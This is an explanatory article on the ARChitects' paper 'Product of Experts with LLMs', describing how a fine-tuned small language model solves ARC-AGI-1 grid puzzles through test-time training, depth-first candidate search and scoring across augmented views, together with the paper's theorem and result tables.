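# The ARChitects' paper "Product of Experts with LLMs: Boosting Performance on ARC Is a Matter of Perspective"

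## The puzzles, the 2024 contest entry and the paper that followed

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), by Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann, is a machine-learning paper about solving the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with a small language model. The researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to give a probability to every possible next symbol in a sequence. In the paper, the same model produces candidate answers to a puzzle and then rates each candidate on rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of that puzzle. The two candidates with the best combined rating become the submission.

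Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, with a reported accuracy of 71.6% on 400 public puzzles at about two cents per puzzle. Most of the method is older. The three had entered a 2024 contest on the ARC benchmark as a team called the ARChitects. Franzen and Disselhoff list the university in Mainz, Germany, as their affiliation, and Hartmann lists Lambda, a cloud-computing company. The team acknowledges on the paper's project page that Lambda also supplied the server on which they developed their models.

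### What a task looks like

Each puzzle, or task, consists of grids of coloured cells. A few worked examples pair an input grid with its output grid, and then comes a test input without an output. The solver has to infer the rule from the examples and supply the missing grid. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells in ten colours, which the task files store as the digits 0 to 9. Here is an invented miniature, with 0 as the black background:

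```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0 0 0     0 3 0     6 0 0     6 0 0     0 0 0     ? ? ?
0 3 0  →  0 3 0     0 0 0  →  6 0 0     0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0     0 0 0     6 0 0     0 0 8     ? ? ?
```

The coloured cell spreads to fill its column, so the answer has 8s down the right-hand side and 0s elsewhere. Real tasks typically come with three examples, according to the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the organisation that maintains the benchmark and runs its contests. Most of the rules in real tasks are harder to find than this one.

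A solver may submit two guesses for each test grid and gets credit if either is exactly right, so a 30×30 answer with one wrong cell earns nothing. Some tasks have two or three test grids, and the half points in scores such as 53.5 presumably come from tasks where the solver got one of two grids right.

Rotating every grid in the miniature by 90 degrees turns the filled column into a filled row, but anyone who understood the first version would understand the second. The same is true after swapping green and blue throughout, or showing the second example first. A reversible change like this to a whole task is called an augmentation, and it should leave the underlying rule intact.

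People barely notice such changes, but a language model receives a grid as one long string, row by row. The three 8s of a filled row are adjacent in that string, while those of a filled column are separated by other symbols. In *The LLM ARChitect*, the technical report on their contest entry, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann observed that the model gave lower probabilities to answers that depended on vertical lines, and that the same task became much easier for it once they had swapped the rows and columns.

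ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private evaluation tasks. The contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 used the private tasks, which remain unpublished, to rank entries. ARC Prize added another 100 "semi-private" tasks in mid-2024 for testing commercial models, but the scores below don't include them.

### The contest

The ARC Prize 2024 ran on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and drew 1,430 teams. Each team submitted a program that had twelve hours to work through the hidden tasks on two Nvidia T4 graphics processors. The program had no internet access, so it could not use a large commercial model. Any model it used had to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory.

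The ARChitects tried several small models whose weights anyone can download. The best was Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, which has eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 also did well. The team fine-tuned these models by training them further on ARC-style puzzles.

The contest program ran a second round of training. The hidden tasks come with worked examples, and the program trained on these before attempting any answers. This is called test-time training, and in *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) credit a rival team, MindsAI, with pioneering it on this benchmark. The ARChitects estimated that it took about five hours and twenty minutes of their twelve hours.

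Their entry solved 53.5% of the private evaluation set, which put the ARChitects second on the leaderboard, behind MindsAI at 55.5%. The next team scored 40%. The ARChitects still took the first prize of $25,000, because MindsAI did not publish its solution and so could not win (ARC Prize, 2024). The same announcement lists *The LLM ARChitect* among five runners-up for a separate paper award, with $2,500 for each runner-up. The team put its code online in a repository called *arc prize 2024* and released the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

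Another run by the ARChitects, using a model with a different training mix, finished after the deadline and scored 56.5, one point above MindsAI. On a set of 100 tasks, one point is one puzzle, and the statistical margin on a score near 50% is about ten points either way, so the order of the top two teams is weak evidence of whose method was better. The gap between their scores and 40% is harder to attribute to luck.

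ARC Prize had reservations about the private set, which had not changed since 2019. Roughly 10,000 submissions over the years had created some risk that methods had adapted to it. The teams in the 2020 contest had solved 49% of the tasks between them, and every team had used some form of brute-force program search. A score of 53.5 was clear progress for a single system in 2024, but a good share of the puzzles had never required much abstraction.

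### What the technical report already contained

The ARChitects argued that small language models often have the ability to solve a puzzle but fail because of how it is presented. Much of their engineering follows from this view. For example, they cut the model's vocabulary, the list of symbols it can read and write, from more than 120,000 entries to 64 or fewer, so that each grid cell is exactly one symbol. An ordinary vocabulary merges some runs of digits into single symbols, which needlessly complicates the grid.

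They also used augmentations at every stage, to create more training material, generate different candidates and score them. Instead of sampling randomly, they used a depth-first search to list every answer whose probability in a given view (one augmented version of the task) exceeded a threshold. They chose two candidates to submit by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each candidate across eight views, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The 2024 entry therefore already used the "product of experts" in the 2025 paper's title, but didn't call it that.

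The team held out 100 randomly chosen tasks from the public evaluation set for testing and added the other 300 to the training data. The 8B model solved 72.5 of the 100 test tasks. Its candidates included the correct grid for about 80, so the selection step missed only seven or eight. When selection used the probabilities from a single view, the same model solved 60.5.

The 3B model with the same training mix also gained twelve points from the extra views, rising from 51.5% to 63.5%. A third model, a 3B Llama, gained only 3.5 points, rising from 51.0% to 54.5%. It had trained on none of the public evaluation tasks, so the team could test it on all 400. Training on some of those tasks may have made the other two models better at judging candidates, though the difference in test sets could also explain part of the gap.

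A second discrepancy is between the scores of 72.5 on public tasks and 53.5 on private ones. The contest hardware forced compromises, and ARC Prize cites anecdotal evidence that people find some sets harder than others, which makes comparisons across sets "tricky". Franzen and colleagues also conceded that the 300 evaluation tasks in their training mix might have inflated their public scores a little.

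### What changed in the paper

A preprint appeared in May 2025 under a different title, and the ICML version followed in July. The ARChitects kept the search and the selection rule from their contest entry, with adjustments. They made larger changes to the model's training data and to how they tested the model.

| | Technical report (2024) | ICML paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of the 8B model | RE-ARC, ConceptARC and 300 or all 400 public evaluation tasks; ARC-Heavy as well in the late run | RE-ARC only |
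| Test-time training | On all hidden tasks together | On each task separately |
| Public test of the 8B model | 100 split-off tasks | All 400 tasks |
| Views used for scoring | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy of the 8B model on that test | 72.5% | 71.6% |

Michael Hodel's RE-ARC has a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks, which can produce any number of new examples of that task. ConceptARC is a set of 176 more puzzles built around basic spatial and semantic concepts. ARC-Heavy is a collection of synthetic tasks generated with language models, and the ARChitects used 200,000 of them in the run that scored 56.5.

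The ARChitects dropped everything except RE-ARC because of a problem they call conceptual leakage. A model trained on one column-filling puzzle will do better on the next one, even if the grids differ, so its score reflects recall as much as inference. Using only RE-ARC does not remove this effect entirely, since the public training tasks may share ideas with the evaluation tasks. But the benchmark provides those tasks for training, and RE-ARC adds no new kinds of task.

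The paper's training data shrank more in variety than in quantity. The 8B model behind the 53.5 score trained on about 368,000 examples, and the one behind the 56.5 score on about 531,000. For the paper, the 8B model made 1,200 passes over RE-ARC, which comes to 480,000 examples if a pass again means one example of each of the 400 tasks.

The change in test-time training also makes the result cleaner. In the contest, the program split the hidden tasks into two halves, one for each processor, and trained on all the examples in a half at once. Each model had therefore practised on dozens of other puzzles from the same test before answering one, and its answer could depend on which puzzles were in its half. In the paper, the program starts each task from the same fine-tuned model and trains it further only on that task's own examples. A cost per task is therefore also meaningful.

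The 8B model's scores in the last row of the table stayed level or fell by a point between the two publications, but they were measured under different conditions. The earlier score comes from 100 tasks, with a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, and from a model that had trained on 300 tasks from the same set. The later one comes from 400 tasks, none of which were in the initial training data. Keeping the score about level under those conditions probably required a better method, although the two figures alone don't show how much better.

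The paper adds material that the technical report lacked, including a theorem about multiplying the model's estimates from several views and a preliminary trial on Sudoku. The authors connect the theorem to Geoffrey Hinton's "products of experts" of 1999. For the trial, they removed half of the cells from valid Sudoku grids, kept only puzzles with a single solution, and set aside 400 of them for testing. Picking the most probable solution gave 70.5% accuracy, and the product over 16 views gave 97.5%. Sudoku suits the method unusually well because rotating a valid grid or relabelling its digits always yields another valid grid, whereas with ARC tasks one can only assume that the rule still holds after such changes.

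### The closest like-for-like comparison

Only the 3B Llama allows a fairly direct comparison between the two publications. For the technical report, the team trained a version on RE-ARC alone, with 368 passes over its 400 tasks. That model solved 218 of the 400 tasks in the public evaluation set, or 54.5%. The paper's 3B model also had 368 passes over RE-ARC and scored 61.4% on the same evaluation set, about 27 tasks more. The report has no matching result for the 8B model because the team did not train one on RE-ARC alone at the time.

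Since the initial training data and the test are the same, the improvement must come largely from later steps. Test-time training became separate for each task, the number of scoring views doubled, and the team adjusted other settings. The team didn't publish results that introduce these changes one at a time, so the seven-point gain can't be attributed to any single change.

During the contest, the ARChitects tried an additional round of training on each task separately. It raised the score slightly, but they dropped it because it took too long. In the paper, they report that varying the parameters of test-time training had only marginal effects. Neither finding suggests one large cause, and several small gains together would fit the evidence at least as well.

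## Preparing the model and searching for candidate answers

Franzen and colleagues write each grid as text, with one token (a single symbol in the model's vocabulary) per cell and a line break at the end of each row. The letter I precedes every input grid, the letter O precedes every output grid, and an end marker follows each output. The vocabulary has 64 tokens: ten digits for the colours, the line break, I and O, three control markers and 48 other letters.

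This keeps tasks fairly short. A 30×30 grid needs 900 tokens for its cells and 30 for line breaks, so even a task with three worked examples and only full-sized grids comes to about 7,400 tokens. Language models are slower on long texts and tend to make more mistakes. The reduced vocabulary also makes the model smaller, because a model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and most of those rows are no longer needed.

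The program writes the 48 other letters, which have nothing to do with grids, as an alphabet before the first example. This slightly improved performance, which surprised the team. They conjecture that the letters act as a buffer for computation, since fine-tuning adjusts their embeddings and every later token can draw on them. They also tried putting extra tokens between the input and output of each example, to allow more computation before the first output cell, but could not clearly tell whether that helped. There is little evidence for the conjecture so far, though it may be right.

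### Fine-tuning on RE-ARC

Adjusting all eight billion parameters of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B would take far more memory than storing them, because the training algorithm keeps additional numbers for every parameter it changes. The ARChitects therefore used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each large matrix W of the original model and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

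W′ = W + BA

The full formula also has a constant scaling factor. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 256, B has 4,096 rows and 256 columns, and A has 256 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2.1 million numbers, an eighth as many. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

However, BA can express only a limited range of corrections. In tests on ordinary language tasks, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better, and it cut the memory for training OpenAI's GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They adapted only the matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. The ARChitects adapted every layer, including the embeddings. They also stored each frozen parameter in only four bits, so eight billion of them take up about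 four gigabytes.

The training data came entirely from RE-ARC. As Hodel explains in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024), each of its 400 generators randomly varies whatever the task's rule leaves open, such as the grid size and the number and colours of objects. The new examples vary more than the originals, and some are much harder. Hodel filters out faulty examples using a separate program for each task that computes the output from the input. Every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples.

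The ARChitects then augmented these examples. Hodel had avoided making new examples with fixed augmentations, partly because they can break a task. If blocks fall to the bottom edge in every example, rotating just one example makes it contradict the others. The ARChitects prevented this by rotating all the grids of a task together. The blocks then slide to the left edge in every example, so the rule changes but stays consistent.

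The model is trained to predict only the output grids, starting with the second example. Nobody could work out the first output without having seen an example, and a solver never has to predict an input grid. The run took 98 hours on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The 3B Llama took 15 hours, with fewer passes over the data.

Leaving out ConceptARC and ARC-Heavy guarded against conceptual leakage but probably lowered performance somewhat. For the 2025 contest, where only the score counted, the ARChitects (2025) started from a model whose training had included ARC-Heavy, and they attribute its strength to the additional data and longer training.

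### Training on a single puzzle

Test-time training uses LoRA again, at rank 32. The program makes 64 small updates per task, each on one augmented copy of the worked examples. The answer to the test input is unknown, so the model learns to predict only the outputs of the worked examples.

Even three examples can provide varied training material. They can appear in six orders and eight orientations, and ten colours allow more than three million permutations, so the 64 copies will practically never repeat. Memorising an output grid is of little use when the next copy has other colours and another orientation, but the underlying rule remains useful.

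This step adds more to the method's accuracy than any other. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, it takes an average of 51 seconds per task, or a little under six hours for all 400. With the 3B Llama, it takes 12 seconds per task.

### What greedy and random sampling miss

The model is now ready to answer, which it does one token at a time. The probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in light of the tokens before it. Suppose that all but two cells of a grid are practically certain, and that the probabilities for those two are as follows:

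```
First cell        Second cell       Whole grid
red    0.70   →   red    0.9    →   0.63
                  blue   0.1    →   0.07
blue   0.25   →   red    0.5    →   0.125
                  blue   0.5    →   0.125
green  0.05   →   anything      →   at most 0.05
```

Greedy sampling takes the most probable token at each step. Here it returns only the grid with probability 0.63, so it misses the correct answer if that is one of the grids at 0.125. It can even miss the most probable grid. If the red branch split evenly into three grids, each would have a probability of 0.23. If blue led to only one grid, that grid would have a probability of 0.25, but greedy sampling would still follow the red branch.

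Random sampling picks each token with the probability that the model gives it. This adds variety, but 63% of the draws in this example return the same grid. A grid with probability 0.125 has only about a 41% chance of appearing in four draws, and it takes 23 draws to raise that to 95%. The program has to generate a full grid for every draw, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

### The depth-first search

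The ARChitects instead list every answer whose probability is above a threshold T. Their search starts from an empty answer with a probability of 1 and extends it token by token. At each step, it multiplies the probability so far by the probability of each possible next token and drops any continuation that falls below T. It follows one of the remaining continuations to the end marker and records the finished grid. Then it returns to the last point with an untried continuation and follows that one, repeating this until none are left.

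With T = 9%, the search in the example above goes like this:

1. Red in the first cell gives 0.70, which is above the threshold. Red in the second cell gives 0.63, and the search records this grid.
2. It returns to the second cell and tries blue. The product is 0.07, so it drops this branch.
3. It returns to the first cell and tries blue, which gives 0.25. Both continuations come to 0.125, and it records both grids.
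4. Green in the first cell gives 0.05. The search drops it without computing anything for the cells that would follow.

Three answers survive, with probabilities of 0.63, 0.125 and 0.125.

Dropping a branch early is safe because every further token multiplies its probability by a number below 1, so a partial answer that has fallen below 9% will stay below it. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) uses the same property in machine translation, but to find the single most probable translation rather than all translations above a threshold.

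A single view can yield at most 11 answers at T = 9%, because the answers are mutually exclusive and the probabilities of twelve would add up to at least 1.08. The same limit applies to partial answers of any given length, so the search never has more than 11 to extend at each position. This keeps it manageable even though there are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a 30×30 grid. In their contest report, Franzen and colleagues found that in practice even a threshold of 5%, which allows about 20 answers, typically produced only a few.

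A language model can cache intermediate results for each token it processes. The search also saves time by reusing these results across branches that begin with the same cells. When it backtracks, it deletes only the part of the cache that belongs to the abandoned branch, so it never has to keep more than one path in memory.

The other measure relies on the model processing a finished text much faster than it generates one, because processing takes a single pass over all the tokens while generating takes one pass per token. From the second view onwards, the program converts the best answer found so far to the new orientation and colours, and has the model process it together with the task. This pass gives the probabilities at every position along that answer, so the search only has to explore the places where another answer might branch off. A bad guess slows the search somewhat but doesn't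 change which answers exceed the threshold.

The program repeats the search in 16 views, using each of the eight orientations twice with new random colours and a new order of examples. It converts the answers back to the original form and merges duplicates. The correct grid is among the candidates if and only if its probability exceeds T in at least one view. This is an advantage over random sampling, which can miss a grid even when its probability exceeds T.

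A more thorough search can also make results worse, because it finds more of the bad answers to which a model gives high probabilities. Stahlberg and Byrne saw this in machine translation. Beam search, the usual method, missed the most probable translation for 58% of their sentences. But when they searched exhaustively, the most probable translation was an empty text for more than half of the sentences, and quality fell sharply. The ARChitects are less exposed to this risk because their search only proposes candidates, and a separate step chooses between them.

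Grid puzzles also suit this kind of search because, with one token per cell, two different texts always describe two different grids, whereas in ordinary prose many wordings give the same answer. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes a related search for general text, which also explores a pruned tree systematically to avoid duplicates. It adds a rule that abandons a branch after ten consecutive tokens match an existing text. Over 85% of the branches cut this way would have led to the same final answer.

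### How the search compares with other methods

Franzen and colleagues tested each method with the 8B model on all 400 public evaluation tasks, using 16 views of each task and an RTX 4090. One of the methods was beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial answers in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. Coverage is the share of tasks for which the correct grid was among the candidates.

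| Method | Coverage | Candidates per task (mean) | Runtime (hours:minutes) | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9:39 | 7.0 GB |
| Random, 2 samples per view | 74.5% | 11.2 | 19:53 | 7.0 GB |
| Random, 4 samples per view | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39:47 | 7.0 GB |
| Beam search, 2 beams | 75.0% | 15.9 | 29:33 | 9.6 GB |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37:36 | 14.0 GB |
| Depth-first, T = 20% | 73.5% | 4.9 | 5:58 | 7.3 GB |
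| Depth-first, T = 9% | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9:32 | 7.3 GB |
| Depth-first, T = 0.5% | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80:56 | 7.3 GB |

At T = 9%, the depth-first search takes as long as greedy sampling and finds the correct grid for about 21 more tasks. Four random samples per view find it for five more tasks than the depth-first search, a difference small enough to be chance, but they take four times as long and return almost twice as many candidates. Many of the random samples were duplicates, with 64 draws per task producing fewer than 18 different grids on average.

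Beam search with four beams has a clearer lead in coverage, with about twelve more tasks than the depth-first search at 9%. It needs roughly twice the memory, because it keeps four paths at once, and takes nearly four times as long. It also keeps the same number of paths however improbable they become, while the depth-first search can stop searching a view early.

The authors advise caution about the runtimes because unsloth, the library they used for the other methods, doesn't include beam search, and a built-in version might be faster. The saving could be large, since going from two beams to four added only eight hours to a run of nearly thirty, so much of the runtime apparently didn't depend on the number of beams. The authors still expect beam search to take far more time overall, because it returns many more wrong candidates and the program then has to score each one.

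The comparison with greedy and random sampling has a similar weakness, which the authors don't discuss. Greedy sampling took about as long as one random sample per view, which suggests that it didn't use a first pass over an earlier answer. That shortcut would speed up greedy sampling too, so some of the speed advantage in the table comes from the shortcut rather than the depth-first search itself. The memory figures and the number of candidates are stronger evidence for the search.

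### Choosing the threshold

Lowering T can only add candidates, so coverage rises as T falls, from 73.5% at T = 20% to 83.5% at T = 0.5%. The paper mistakenly describes coverage as "monotonically increasing in T", probably because the horizontal axis of the accompanying plot shows the negative logarithm of the threshold, which grows as T shrinks.

Runtime and the number of wrong candidates also rise, much faster than coverage. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 9% finds the correct grid for ten more tasks and takes about 21 extra minutes of computing per task gained. Lowering it from 9% to 0.5% adds another 30 tasks but takes well over two hours for each. The average task then has 85 candidates, from which only two guesses can be submitted.

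The ARChitects had to set the threshold T by trial because they couldn't know in advance what probability the model would give to the correct answer. They found values between 5% and 20% reasonable and settled on 9%, at which the search takes about as long as greedy sampling. The best value also depends on the model and its training. When a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, the search has fewer branches to explore and runs faster at any given threshold.

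Available computing time has strongly influenced the choice of threshold. In the 2024 contest, which had a twelve-hour limit, the ARChitects used 17%. For 2025, they extended the idea of checking a guess in one pass. A simple heuristic proposes the next 16 to 32 tokens, and the model checks them together. This made the search about 4.7 times faster, and they lowered the threshold to 7%.

It is less clear how much the exact value affects the final score. Guillermo Barbadillo, a competitor in the 2025 contest, adapted the team's code to ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, and tried four thresholds between 35% and 10%. According to *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup* (2025), runtime rose from 3.3 to 5.5 hours as the threshold fell, while scores stayed between 9.3 and 10.7 with no clear trend. Barbadillo also submitted one configuration to the contest five times with different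 random seeds, and the scores varied by up to 3.5 points, so an effect of a point or two would have been hard to detect.

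## Choosing the answer with a product of experts

At T = 9%, the search returns about nine candidates per task, but the program may submit only two. Franzen and colleagues choose these two by rating every candidate in 16 views and multiplying the ratings, which solves 71.6% of the tasks in the public evaluation set. Submitting the two candidates that reach the highest probability in any view solves 63.5%. The correct grid is among the candidates for 76.0% of the tasks, so no selection rule could solve more.

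### Why the most probable answer is often wrong

The model writes an answer row by row from the top left corner and cannot go back, so it sometimes has to choose a cell's colour before it has computed what that colour depends on. For example, a task's outputs might all have alternating red and blue rows, be as tall as their inputs, and end with a red row at the bottom. The colour of the top row then depends on whether the number of rows is odd or even. Suppose the model gives the wrong colour a probability of 60%. Once it has written that row, the others only have to continue the pattern, so each gets a probability near 1. The whole grid is then wrong but has a probability of almost 60%.

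If we turn the task upside down, the red row comes first in every example, so the model doesn't need to count. The wrong answer now begins with a blue row, which the model might give a probability of 1%. Multiplying the probabilities from the two views gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for the wrong grid and 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396 for the correct one.

Franzen and colleagues add that the model was never trained to recover from its own mistakes. As a result, an early error leads to more errors, and the resulting grid can have a surprisingly high probability.

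Independent evidence suggests that writing order matters a great deal. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained small language models on 1.8 million Sudoku puzzles. A model trained to fill the empty cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2% of new puzzles, while the same kind of model trained on solutions that began with the easiest cells solved 87.2%. Rotations and reflections let a model start from any of the four corners and work along either rows or columns, though they don't let it pick the easiest cell.

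### The score

To rate a candidate s in view j, the program applies the same augmentation to the task and the candidate. The model then processes both in a single pass, which gives the probability qⱼ(s) that it would have written exactly this answer in this view. With m views, the score is

score(s) = q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₘ(s)

The 16 scoring views use the same eight orientations as the search, but new random colours and a new order of examples. This should reduce the advantage of a candidate that made the list through one lucky combination of colours.

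For the theory, Franzen and colleagues use the geometric mean of the views and rescale it so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1:

Q(s) = score(s)^(1/m) / Z

Z is the sum of score(s)^(1/m) over all possible answers. Nobody could compute it for a large grid, but ranking the candidates doesn't require it. Taking the mth root preserves the order of positive numbers, and Z is the same for every candidate, so score(s) and Q(s) give the same ranking.

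The name comes from Geoffrey Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999), which proposed combining several models, or "experts", by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result. For example, one expert could give a high probability to sentences whose tenses agree, and another to sentences whose subject and verb agree in number. Only sentences that satisfy both conditions would have a high probability in the product. If the probabilities were averaged instead, a high probability from one expert could make up for a low one from another.

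Hinton wanted to train the experts together so that each would rule out different mistakes, and *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) gave a practical method for this. The ARChitects show a single model 16 versions of a task, and they don't train its predictions on those versions to complement each other. Their method is more exactly a "logarithmic opinion pool", an older term Hinton used for a weighted geometric mean of models that already exist.

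### An example with two views

Suppose there are three possible answers, of which A is correct:

| Answer | View 1 | View 2 | Product | Sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.0069 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

A different wrong answer scores highest in each view, while the correct answer, A, scores moderately well in both. The product ranks A first by a wide margin. The sum and the maximum both rank B and C above A, so neither of the two guesses is correct. The minimum, which ranks each answer by its lowest score in any view, also picks A.

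### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 concerns the distance between the combined estimate Q and the true distribution P, where P(s) is the probability that s is a correct answer to the task. For an unambiguous task, P is 1 for one grid and 0 for all others, but the theorem also covers tasks with several valid answers. It assumes that augmentations don't change P, so each view gives an estimate of the same P.

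The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an estimate q, it is

KL(P‖q) = Σ P(s) × log(P(s) / q(s))

where the sum runs over all answers and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if q equals P and grows as q gives less probability to answers that are actually correct. If A is the only correct answer, it is simply −log q(A).

According to the theorem, the divergence of Q equals the average divergence of the single views plus log Z, and log Z is never positive. The proof has three steps:

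1. Taking the logarithm of Q turns the product into an average: log Q(s) = (1/m) × Σ log qⱼ(s) − log Z.
2. Putting this into the definition of KL(P‖Q) gives the average of the divergences KL(P‖qⱼ), plus log Z. The last term keeps its full size because the probabilities P(s) add up to 1.
3. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers. Z is the sum of the geometric means over all answers, so it cannot exceed the sum of the ordinary averages. That sum is 1, because the probabilities in each view add up to 1. Z is therefore at most 1, and log Z at most 0.

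Z equals 1 only if all views agree on every answer. The more they disagree, the smaller Z becomes and the more Q improves on the average view.

In the example, A has a probability of 0.30 in both views, so each view has a divergence of −log 0.30 = 1.204. The geometric means are 0.300 for A and 0.083 each for B and C. They add up to Z = 0.466, so log Z is −0.763 and the divergence of Q should be 1.204 − 0.763 = 0.441. Computing it directly gives the same result, since Q(A) is 0.300 / 0.466 = 0.644 and −log 0.644 is about 0.44.

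Hinton stated this theorem as an inequality in 1999, for views with any weights, and pointed out that the gap between the two sides is −log Z. The authors don't present the theorem as new.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem doesn't favour products over sums. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. It follows that the plain average of the views also has a divergence no greater than the average divergence of the single views. In the example above, the plain average gives A a probability of 0.30, so it meets this bound exactly, while the product does much better. But the numbers can also favour the sum:

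| Answer | View 1 | View 2 | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.0245 | 0.54 |

These two views have an average divergence of 2.36 and the product has a lower one, 1.46, as the theorem requires. The plain average is lower still, at 0.79, and the first view alone has 0.11. The product ranks B and C highest, so both guesses are wrong even though the theorem holds. Franzen and colleagues write that the correct answer "remains viable" as long as no view gives it a probability of zero. That is true, but a probability near zero in one view can be enough to keep it out of the top two.

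The example also shows two other limits of the theorem. The theorem compares the product with the average view, but the best single view can be far better than either. It also concerns divergence, whereas a task counts as solved if the correct grid is among the top two, so a rule can reduce divergence without solving more tasks.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, studied a family of averages that runs from the minimum to the maximum. They proved that the geometric mean, the plain average and everything between them give any answer a log probability at least as high as the average of the single models' log probabilities. They found counterexamples for every rule outside this range. When they combined groups of ten neural networks on two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, neither the geometric mean nor the plain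 average was better on all three. The better choice therefore depends on the data, so whether the product is better on ARC has to be tested.

### The product against other rules

Franzen and colleagues compared four rules on the candidates from each search method. All results are two-guess accuracies of the 8B model on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with 16 scoring views:

| Source of candidates | Maximum | Sum | Minimum | Product |
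|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63.3% | 66.1% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Random, 2 samples per view | 64.5% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| Random, 4 samples per view | 63.5% | 67.1% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Beam search, 2 beams | 63.1% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 61.9% | 65.0% | 67.9% | 71.6% |
| Depth-first, T = 20% | 63.5% | 66.4% | 68.1% | 70.0% |
| Depth-first, T = 9% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
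| Depth-first, T = 0.5% | 63.3% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 71.8% |

The product scores highest in every row, and its lead over the runner-up ranges from 1.5 to 4 points. At T = 9%, it solves about 20 more tasks than the sum and 32 more than the maximum. The eight rows share the same model and tasks, and their candidates must overlap heavily, so they are not independent confirmations. But because all the rules face the same tasks, a difference of 20 is unlikely to be chance. I am less sure about the gap of 11 or 12 tasks between the product and the minimum at T = 9%, because the authors don't report how many tasks only one of the two rules solved.

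The minimum beats the sum in seven of the eight rows, even though it lacks the guarantee that Razafindralambo and colleagues proved for the plain average, so a guarantee about log probabilities is evidently a poor guide to which rule picks the right grid. The result also suggests that low ratings are especially informative here. Wrong grids often get high ratings in some views, but it is apparently less common for a correct grid to get a very low rating in one.

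This comparison can't show an advantage over a random single view because it doesn't include a single-view rule, although "Product of Experts with LLMs" states that the advantage "can clearly be seen" there. The ARChitects' contest report is better evidence because it compared eight views with a single one and found a clear gain.

### Where selection becomes the limit

More candidates help only if the program can still find the correct one. It mostly can when T is lowered from 20% to 9%, which raises coverage by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.6. Lowering T further to 0.5% raises coverage from 76.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy only from 71.6% to 71.8%, a gain of less than one task. The whole run, including test-time training and scoring, then takes 135 hours instead of 21.

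This isn't because the product fails completely on long lists. At T = 0.5%, the two guesses still include the correct grid for 86% of the tasks where it is available, compared with 94% at T = 9%. Franzen and colleagues also compared the correct grid's rank before and after scoring. When it had not started in first place, the product improved its rank in most cases.

The correct grids that appear only at the lower threshold are unusually hard to select because the model gave each of them a probability of at most 9% in all 16 search views. The same model then scores the candidates in the same eight orientations. If it applies the wrong rule in every view, multiplying its estimates won't correct the mistake. The extra wrong candidates may also have displaced some correct answers that the program had chosen at T = 9%, but the published totals don't show how often.

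A perfect selection step would add 4.4 points at T = 9% and almost 12 at T = 0.5%. To get the larger gain, the ARChitects would probably need a better judge of candidates, such as a stronger model or one that makes different mistakes.

### ConceptARC and Sudoku

To check that they hadn't tuned the method too closely to the evaluation tasks, Franzen and colleagues ran it on ConceptARC with unchanged settings. It scored 73.3% with two guesses. The model had not trained on these puzzles, so this is good evidence that the whole procedure carries over to similar tasks. It is weaker evidence for the product itself, because they give no ConceptARC results for the other selection rules.

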